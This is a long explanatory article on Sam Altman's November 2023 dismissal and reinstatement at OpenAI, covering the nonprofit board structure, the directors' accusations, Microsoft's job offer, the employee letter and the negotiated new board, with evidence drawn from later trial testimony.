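# Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, the employee letter and the WilmerHale review

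## How Altman was fired, and the two views of his return

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and a co-founder. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered Altman a job, and nearly all of the staff threatened to follow him there. On the night of November 21, the board agreed to take him back. Only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. People still disagree about whether this outcome rescued OpenAI or defeated the one body with the power to dismiss its chief executive. The disagreement is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's legal structure, which was unlike that of almost any other technology company.

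### The structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a tax-exempt charity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its board later concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for the research, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could sell stakes to investors.

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, three scholars of tax and nonprofit law, describes OpenAI's legal structure. The nonprofit owned a small management company, which was the general partner of a limited partnership. Employees and outside investors held stakes in the partnership, with a cap on what they could earn. The partnership held most of an operating company, OpenAI LLC, and Microsoft held a minority. Because the management company ran both the partnership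 and the operating company, whoever controlled the nonprofit's board controlled everything underneath. Investors had notice of this in the operating agreement, which advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors and can sue them. A nonprofit has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and that typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue them over a breach. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove any member in writing, without a meeting or warning. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week after the firing, described the board as answerable only to itself. Microsoft, which eventually invested $13 billion,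 had no board seat.

Altman had presented this arrangement as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, in a remark that Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, set beside the events of November. (OpenAI has since replaced the structure. Under the version described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, in force since October 2025, the nonprofit holds 26% of a public benefit corporation, appoints its directors, and shares ownership with Microsoft at roughly 27%.)

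### The dismissal

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These four, called "the prior board" below, were a majority only because three other directors had left earlier that year.

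The board fired Altman on a Friday. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. OpenAI gave no example of what he had said or withheld. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was to stay on as president; he resigned the same day. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, relay Brockman's account that Murati was the only member of the management team who had known in advance.

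By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board was discussing Altman's return under pressure from investors and employees. Those talks failed, and on Sunday, November 19, the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's offer and the employee letter followed on Monday.

### What the directors said he had done

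The fuller explanation came out slowly, some of it in interviews in 2024 and much more in sworn testimony in 2026. In May 2024 Toner said the board took so long to act because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident. After years of this, she said, all four directors concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). In video testimony two years later, Toner again named no single decisive event. The board described "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

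For Toner, the process began when Sutskever approached her. He had been considering concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to his court testimony, which Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) summarizes. Sutskever wrote up the case for the other directors and included about 70 pages of internal messages and documents. In May 2026 he confirmed under oath that he had written a memo accusing Altman of damaging trust and productivity through a "consistent pattern of lying" and by setting executives against one another.

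Sutskever's memo is probably the strongest evidence on the directors' side. He worked with Altman daily, and he wrote it before there was any lawsuit it could influence. He also changed sides within days, signed the employee letter, and later said he regretted his part in the removal. But Ortutay and O'Brien report that he told the court he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, which doesn't imply that the memo was wrong.

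The best-known specific incident is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner testified she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because the board was used to knowing little. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, gave a similar account. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness on this subject, but she and Toner agree on the central fact. The launch was also a year old when the board fired Altman. The directors' main worry was Altman's leadership and his dealings with investors,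 according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, and Toner did not present the launch as a safety scandal.

The charge about safety approvals is more serious and less settled. McCauley accused Altman of misleading colleagues about whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the firing, needed an internal safety review before launch. Musk's lawyers put the same allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified that no nonprofit board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted that Schizer was paid $1,500 an hour and had been told to assume the facts, so his testimony is not evidence that the allegation is true.

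Toner's own place on the board was also at issue. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic. Toner says Altman then began lying to other directors to push her out. If so, the directors saw an example of the behavior while they were deciding how to respond to it. It also meant that one of the four votes to fire him came from someone with a personal grievance, as Altman's supporters can fairly point out.

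Murati's testimony is harder to assign to either view. She described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said he was at times deceptive with her. Her account closely matches Sutskever's memo. Yet she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a better justification than they had given.

Altman answered all this on May 12, 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, as quoted by California Insider, adding that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went through the former colleagues who had called Altman dishonest. Altman disagreed with them and acknowledged only miscommunication and a breakdown of trust, according to a second report in The Mendocino Voice (2026). Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so" (Hairsine,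 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). The two sides agree that the board stopped trusting him but disagree about whether he gave it reason to.

### Musk v. Altman

All of this sworn testimony comes from a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024 over a different matter. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a means of enriching themselves, with Microsoft's help. Two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. OpenAI responded that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm, had failed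 to get control of it, and was now trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

Musk's lawyers raised the 2023 firing in the case because they wanted to show that Altman could not be believed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers as saying during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

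On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, outside a statute of limitations of two to three years. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict concerned only the timing of the suit, the trial produced a large body of sworn evidence about what happened between Altman and his board but no ruling on it. The verdict neither clears Altman of deceiving the directors nor proves the testimony against him.

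### The competing views of the return

Altman's defenders hold that his return reversed a hasty decision that was destroying the company. Altman said he was angry and hurt and did not at first want to go back, but then became "willing to run back into the burning building to try to save it". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he offered to take in Altman, Brockman and any departing staff to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would have cost Microsoft its investment. Many employees took Altman's side in the letter. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board under the agreement, sided with Altman through his actions, announcing in March 2024 that Altman was rejoining the board.

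Two people who doubted Altman's honesty also thought that his removal might destroy OpenAI. Murati, who had just described him as a source of chaos, told the court that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever gave the same fear as his reason for switching sides. Their agreement makes the defenders' factual premise look sound, but it doesn't show who was responsible for the danger.

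Critics answer that the board had good reasons and was overpowered. Toner and McCauley maintain that their job was to oversee the chief executive and that they could not do it with someone whose word they did not trust. McCauley said she had joined in 2018 believing that the organization's structure would let it "resist pressure from investors". After the firing, she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup". On this view, some of the pressure that defenders describe as a spontaneous collapse was organized.

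Aprill and colleagues give the critics conditional legal support. They write that the directors seemed to worry that they could no longer supervise Altman or tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes, and that if this was their concern, they were acting responsibly and fulfilling their duties. This judgment covers the kind of reason the board had for firing Altman, but not how it fired him, which many of the defenders' complaints are about.

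The critics' other grievance is that the accountability they had been promised never came. Altman would return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified to a concern that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Altman had also accepted an inquiry into his conduct as part of the deal. The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, and it ended in a short public summary.

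A third view is that the board's legal power could not have withstood staff and investors acting together, whether or not the board was right about Altman. Responding to Altman's assurance of June 2023, the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI's founders feared shareholders, so they built a board that no shareholder could vote out or sue. But the company still needed engineers with rare skills and enormous amounts of computing power, and it could not afford to pay for either wholly in cash, so it paid partly in equity. The chapter calls the people and firms it paid this way "superstakeholders", because they want profit as much as any shareholder does and can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be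 "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. When employees and Microsoft wanted the same thing, the chapter argues, the directors could either give in or put the whole organization at risk, including its charitable mission.

The chapter says that outsiders may never fully understand the episode and that it offers only speculation. It still treats the return as a sign that OpenAI had drifted from its mission, which puts it closer to the critics than to Altman. Its claim about leverage is better supported than its claim about motive. The first depends only on the fact that the staff and Microsoft could leave and take the company's value with them, which nobody on either side denies. The second, that the staff used this leverage because of their equity, is inferred from how much money was at stake, with no direct evidence of what the employees were thinking.

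## The Microsoft job offer and the employee letter

Some OpenAI employees threatened to leave within hours of Altman's firing, before Microsoft had offered them jobs. Over the next two days, Microsoft gave staff the option of moving there together.

### Microsoft's offer

Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was fired. In an email that weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to pledge loyalty and say they would resign. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a few other researchers had already quit on Friday night. GeekWire, a technology news site, found these details in the exhibits from Musk v. Altman. Musk's side selected many of the exhibits, so the record is partial, but people wrote the messages during the crisis rather than for a courtroom.

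On Saturday morning, November 18, Nadella texted Altman: "I have one idea." That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and would file the papers when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk". Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* reports that Microsoft had established the company by the morning after the firing, but Smith's message indicates that the papers were still unfiled on Saturday evening.

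Altman therefore went into Sunday's talks with a fallback, and he used it. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes texts between him and Murati which show that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that the board arrangement D'Angelo was working on "doesn't work" and that they had to start preparing for "plan b". Altman also had another option. Brockman told the podcast Farnam Street about a backup company, "Phoenix", designed at Altman's house the morning after the firing. But *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, by the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, estimated that a startup would probably have set the group back more than a year. Microsoft already had the computers and a long-term agreement giving it access to OpenAI's technology.

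After the board chose Shear, Nadella made the offer public in a post at 7:53 a.m. UTC on November 20 (Nadella, 2023). It was 11:53 p.m. on November 19 in San Francisco, so accounts give both dates. He wrote that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new advanced AI research team at Microsoft. He also said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear.

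Microsoft's promise to hire everyone at OpenAI became public through the employee letter, whose signers wrote that the company had assured them of these positions. Nadella had not made that promise in his post. Microsoft declined to comment on the letter that Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* recounts a later Business Insider report that Microsoft had agreed to hire everyone at the same pay, but only verbally, with nothing legally binding.

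Hiring the whole team would have cost Microsoft roughly $25 billion, according to one estimate. That would have matched employees' pay and their unvested equity, the stakes they would earn only by staying longer. The estimate probably came from Microsoft. The American Bazaar attributes it to the company, citing Nadella's testimony, and GeekWire reports that Nadella confirmed the figure in a deposition. Gulf News, however, attributes it to one of OpenAI's co-founders.

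Nadella testified that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing". He said the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave and "go to our competition". Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* that at the trial he named Google and Musk's xAI as places he did not want Altman and Brockman to end up, and said "We wanted to hang on to the band". His reluctance to hire the team is believable, if only because Microsoft would have paid $25 billion to rebuild a lab in which it had already invested heavily, and might have lost some of its earlier investment.

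The employees' threat to resign could work only if the directors believed they would carry it out. Before Microsoft's offer, an employee who quit would have given up unvested equity and had to look for work without knowing how many colleagues would follow. Only Microsoft could offer employees the same colleagues with Altman still in charge, though other companies were also recruiting them. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, named Marc Benioff of Salesforce as Nadella's main rival.

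Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors. She said Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave ..." and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) also reports Nadella's explanation that he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit. The two accounts are compatible, because Nadella feared a mass exit and his offer made one much easier.

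The remaining directors held out through Monday, after both Microsoft's offer and the employee letter, so Fortune's (2023) claim that Nadella "forced the board's hand" is a little too strong.

### The letter

The staff addressed their letter to the board on Monday, November 20. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a news article from that day, prints it in full. The signers' main charge was incompetence. They wrote that the way the board had fired Altman and removed Brockman as a director had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also made several specific complaints:

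- The directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests for specific facts.
- OpenAI's leadership team had come to believe that the directors were negotiating in bad faith.
- The directors had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days, against the company's interests.
- The directors had said to senior managers that OpenAI's destruction could be "consistent with the mission".

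Testimony from a board member supports the last complaint. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her view is a defensible reading of a charity's duties, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company, but it was an alarming thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on that company.

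The signers demanded that all current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd, a former congressman, had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. The letter did not set a date for the board to comply. The signers first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, which left each of them free to stay, and then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands.

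In the letter, the staff objected to the process, the lack of evidence and the directors' competence. They did not say that Altman had been candid with the board, so someone who thought he was frequently dishonest could have signed it without contradiction, and at least two people probably did.

The letter also did not come entirely spontaneously from the staff. In the texts that Field describes, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Altman therefore knew about the letter before the board received it and took an interest in its timing. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. She did not name the firm or her source, so this claim is much weaker than the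 texts. Most petitions have organizers, and employees can sincerely support a text that someone else wrote.

### The number of signers

The number of signatures rose throughout Monday. Before noon Eastern time, Shontell reported over 500 from about 700 employees. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600. By 5:10 p.m. Eastern the number was 738 out of around 770, and by the end of the day it was 747 of 770, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave "at least 725". Later accounts often give 745, while Field gives "more than 750".

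The signature counts differ mostly because outlets took them at different hours. Good Morning America's lower figure on Tuesday is a minimum and probably came from an earlier copy of the list. The headcount was also approximate, so Shontell divided by 700 and others by 770. With 745 signatures, the share is about 97%, and none of the late counts puts it below 94%.

Two other letters from the same week are sometimes confused with this one, though both raised concerns rather than supporting Altman. On November 22 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a powerful AI discovery. The report connected the warning with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve math problems at the level of grade-school students. The reasons for the firing that Toner and Sutskever have since given under oath concern Altman's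 honesty and management, not a research breakthrough. The other letter, which Musk shared on X on November 21, was anonymous. Its writers, who said they were former OpenAI employees, accused Altman of deceit and manipulation and asked the board to look further into his conduct. Because it was anonymous, the letter is poor evidence about Altman or about what the current staff thought.

### Sutskever and Murati

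Sutskever and Murati both signed the employee letter, even though they had supplied the case against Altman. Sutskever had written the memo for the other directors, and by his own account most of its screenshots came from Murati.

Shortly before the letter became public, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. At the trial, he said he had changed his position because he feared for the company's survival, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. But he did not withdraw his criticism of Altman. He told the court that an environment in which executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal", and he criticized his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and relying on poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

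Sutskever may also have signed the letter to prevent a merger with Anthropic. That weekend the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were more open to it. Bringing Altman back would have ruled out the merger, but the talks with Anthropic were extremely brief, and Sutskever did not give them as his reason for signing.

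Murati was the letter's first signatory. Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign, offering as evidence that Sutskever had "signed our petition". Like Sutskever, she later cited the danger of collapse, in testimony reported by Khaleej Times. She stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related". By her account, she had not reversed her position, because she had wanted him to manage better and had never asked for his removal.

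Toner disputes this. She testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, and the directors could have told the staff more themselves. Still, her point changes how one should read the letter, because hundreds of people complained that they had seen no written evidence when Murati, the first signer, had provided much of it. Most signers had no chance to examine the allegations against Altman, so their signatures were not a verdict on them.

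### Loyalty, money and pressure

The best evidence that the support was real comes from before the offer. Microsoft had not publicly promised jobs or matching equity when Pachocki and others resigned on Friday. According to SemiAnalysis, most employees posted hearts or other messages of support for Altman and Brockman on Saturday night. Sutskever testified that he had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way". The resignations are stronger evidence than the hearts because those who resigned gave up their jobs, but there were only a few of them, and they were senior researchers who could easily have found work elsewhere.

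The near unanimity rules out the idea that a small faction around Altman produced the revolt. It is weaker evidence of what employees privately thought, because one would also expect 97% to sign if signing was easy and refusing was awkward.

Signing was in most employees' financial interest. Thrive Capital, possibly with other investors, was due to buy their shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would close at the beginning of December. They had not yet been paid, and Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one employee who told Business Insider that Altman was not an ideal chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake.

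The tender offer gave employees a reason to want Altman back at OpenAI rather than to move to Microsoft, where they would have lost the chance to sell their shares. Consistent with this, current and former staff also told Business Insider that the threat to leave was a bluff. One current employee said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the big companies. Another doubted that Microsoft would pay for the equity employees gave up. If these people were typical, Microsoft's offer made the threat look credible to the directors without making many employees willing to carry it out. But they spoke anonymously and after they had won, when calling the threat a bluff could no longer weaken their position.

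A typical employee probably stood to lose a few million dollars. Dividing Microsoft's $25 billion estimate by 770 employees gives an average of about $32 million, but a few very large stakes may have raised that figure. Business Insider put the usual equity package at $2 million over four years, with some workers getting far more. At the 2026 trial, Brockman acknowledged holding about $30 billion in OpenAI shares, and Sutskever about $7 billion, when the company was worth some $850 billion. At the 2023 valuation of $86 billion, those stakes would be roughly $3 billion and $700 million. The conversion is rough because OpenAI has since restructured and issued new shares. It is also unclear how much of the founders' equity Microsoft's estimate covered.

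Money was not everyone's motive. Sutskever, who held one of the largest stakes, testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend, though his testimony is the only evidence of this.

The claims of pressure are less well documented. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. In May 2024 Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Colleagues could see who had signed, so by Monday evening the few who had not stood out, and Altman would be able to identify them if he came back.

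One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024. He says that before his dismissal a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". Transformer reported his account in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* and got no comment from the company. His case is suggestive, but he says the main reason for the firing was a security memo he had shared with directors. The firing also happened months later, so it cannot show what people feared on November 20.

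Better evidence could separate these motives. Almost everyone eventually signed, so the order of signing would be more informative than the final list. If employees with little equity signed as early as those with a lot, money would look less important. A surge in signatures just after Nadella's announcement would suggest that the offer mattered, while holdouts signing in large numbers once most of their team had signed would suggest pressure. It would also help to have private messages from that night and to compare how OpenAI later treated the two dozen or so non-signers with how it treated similar colleagues who signed. An anonymous vote would have been the best test, but a much weaker threat to the board.

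## The agreement of November 21 and the new board

By Sunday, November 19, two days after the firing, the directors had agreed in principle to step down. But they refused to do so officially and were vetting candidates to replace them, Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that afternoon in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*. By then, the argument was mostly about who would control OpenAI after the directors left.

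### Why the weekend talks failed

Altman was open to returning but wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, including the removal of the existing directors. Murati, still interim chief executive, pressed his case, as did Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Lightcap had told staff on Saturday that the firing was not a response to malfeasance or to OpenAI's financial or safety practices, which made it harder for the directors to justify holding out. According to Chang and colleagues, Nadella was leading the talks between the factions, and several people already expected Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, to join the new board.

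The directors wanted an independent investigation, no board seat for Altman or Brockman, and successors whom Altman did not control. These demands followed from their complaint that they could not rely on what he told them, since a board he chose would have been no better able to check him. The Verge Today quotes a text in which Murati told Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". She was describing the other side in a negotiation, so her text shows how Altman's camp understood the directors, not necessarily what they had said.

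Murati also tried to rehire Altman and Brockman, and she told Altman that D'Angelo knew. The effort failed, and late on Sunday Sutskever told staff that Altman would not be coming back, according to Fortune (2023). By replacing Murati with Shear, the directors removed a chief executive who was working against them. But they still had no agreement with Altman, and within a day they also faced Microsoft's job offer and the employee letter. Toner later said that a company lawyer had also tried to pressure her, using what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

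### Shear and the terms

Shear, whom the directors had appointed, threatened to resign unless they provided evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If he had resigned, OpenAI would have lost its third chief executive in less than a week. By Tuesday, November 21, he was talking to the remaining directors about a settlement. Altman later credited him with a "key and constructive role" in reaching it, and Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

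OpenAI announced an agreement in principle that night. Both sides had given something up:

| Issue | Altman's side | The directors | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Altman | Shear | Altman |
| The prior board | All four leave | Successors independent of Altman | Three leave, D'Angelo stays |
| Seats for Altman and Brockman | Altman wanted one | None | None for now |
| Inquiry | Accepted as part of the deal | Independent investigation | Investigation goes ahead |

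The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the investigation had been announced earlier that week and would continue under the agreement. This probably made it one of the easier terms to settle, since Altman would be running the company again during it.

The directors therefore formally got most of what they had asked for. But the new board would oversee the investigation and could give Altman a seat whenever it liked, so the value of these concessions depended mostly on who the new directors were.

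### The text thread

Altman discussed that choice by text with Microsoft's executives on November 21. The exchange became public in Musk v. Altman, at first with the names of the unsuccessful candidates blacked out. Many of the names were restored during Nadella's testimony on May 11, 2026.

In the morning Altman told Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish". The plan then was for a board of five. Nadella asked whether the board would still be Summers, one other person and "you three", which suggests that he expected Altman to be a director. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed and the other places were still "up in air", according to GeekWire.

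Microsoft's executives firmly opposed two candidates. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud. He suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran video game executive and venture capitalist, before Nadella pointed out that Gordon had sat on Amazon's board for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Google also competed with OpenAI, so someone with no stake in Microsoft could have raised the same concern about Greene.

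GeekWire lists the executives' own suggestions from the unredacted thread. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith suggested Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, who both had Netflix experience. Scott's longer list included Jeff Weiner, who used to run LinkedIn, and Emilie Choi, the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Scott also offered, not very seriously, to quit Microsoft for six months and serve on the board himself, and Nadella gave that a thumbs down.

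Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". He also said that nobody had given him a specific reason for the firing. The directors wanted people who could stand up to Altman. Nadella was looking for experienced managers who would prevent another crisis, and although such a manager might also stand up to Altman, he was not selecting for that.

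Later in the day Altman proposed a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive but not a director, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing. Smith called the proposal too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, describing Summers as smart but "so mercurial." He presumably meant that Summers would have the deciding vote, because D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman and Altman's supporters had been asking for Taylor.

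Altman replied that he would accept it, given his conversations with Summers and the situation. "it's bullshit but i want to save this," he wrote, and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number. Altman ended by thanking the Microsoft executives and saying he looked forward to a long-term arrangement "you can really depend on".

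### Who chose the board

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread shows how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit's board despite having no formal role in governing it. GeekWire took a similar view, calling Microsoft's part "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions, according to GeekWire, which followed the testimony from the courtroom audio.

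The result mostly supports Nadella. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, and none of them joined the board at first, according to The American Bazaar. Summers joined over Smith's objection. Taylor's name was circulating by Sunday and appeared in the employee letter on Monday. Summers was already confirmed when Nadella asked about him on Tuesday, and D'Angelo was already on the board. In the thread, Microsoft was therefore screening people for seats that nobody filled that week.

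Smith's failed objection is not conclusive, though. Altman asked Microsoft's executives for their assent and they gave it, so nobody knows what he would have done if they had refused. They did flatly refuse Greene, and she did not become a director. If the directors had proposed her, Microsoft helped to block a choice made by the nonprofit's own board, but if Altman was only trying out an idea, he took the executives' advice. The messages that GeekWire quotes don't show which of these happened.

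Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had examined Microsoft's role before any of this was public. It opened its investigation in December 2023 and read internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the November events. It found that Microsoft had minimal direct communication with the directors, that Altman passed on Microsoft's views about the new board, and that Microsoft's role in choosing it was "not decisive". It also found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

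This is the best independent evidence on the question, but the CMA was deciding whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy, a merger-law test with a much higher bar than improper influence over a charity. The CMA also withheld the passage that follows "not decisive", so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The campaign group Foxglove said that dropping the case showed the regulator had been "defanged" (BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*), but it was criticising the CMA's willingness to act and added no evidence about the board.

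Nadella is right that the directors could legally ignore him. In practice, Microsoft's preferences reached them mainly through the terms Altman would accept, and Altman could be demanding because Microsoft's job offer still stood. On the morning of November 21, Scott publicly confirmed that the offer covered all OpenAI staff. On Sunday, Altman and Nadella had rejected D'Angelo's plan for the board. That rejection is better evidence for Musk's side than most of the Tuesday thread, because it went to a director.

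The directors also had a veto, because appointing a new member required three of their four votes. Even with Sutskever now on Altman's side, at least two of Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had to agree to appoint Taylor and Summers.

Altman's wording also suggests that he did not get the board he wanted. People don't usually describe their preferred plan as "bullshit" or say that they would "accept" it. He put the three names to Microsoft, but he may well have been relaying terms from Shear's talks with the directors. Most plausibly, Altman and the directors bargained over the board, with Microsoft having an informal say through Altman.

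The directors can fairly be said to have agreed under duress, since nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave, so their consent is poor evidence that they thought the new board was a good one. But if Altman or Microsoft had been able to dictate the names, D'Angelo probably wouldn't have kept his seat and Altman probably wouldn't have lost his.

### The formal return, the observer seat and Summers

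The changes took effect on November 29. In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor announced that Altman was chief executive again, that Murati was returning to her old post and that Sutskever was leaving the board. Pachocki and two other researchers who had quit were back, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost any employees.

He also thanked Taylor and Summers, along with Hurd and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, for putting their lives on hold to help. Taylor and Summers, who were about to oversee the investigation of Altman, had therefore taken part in the effort that ended with his return. They may have been acting as neutral mediators, since the directors had to accept them as well.

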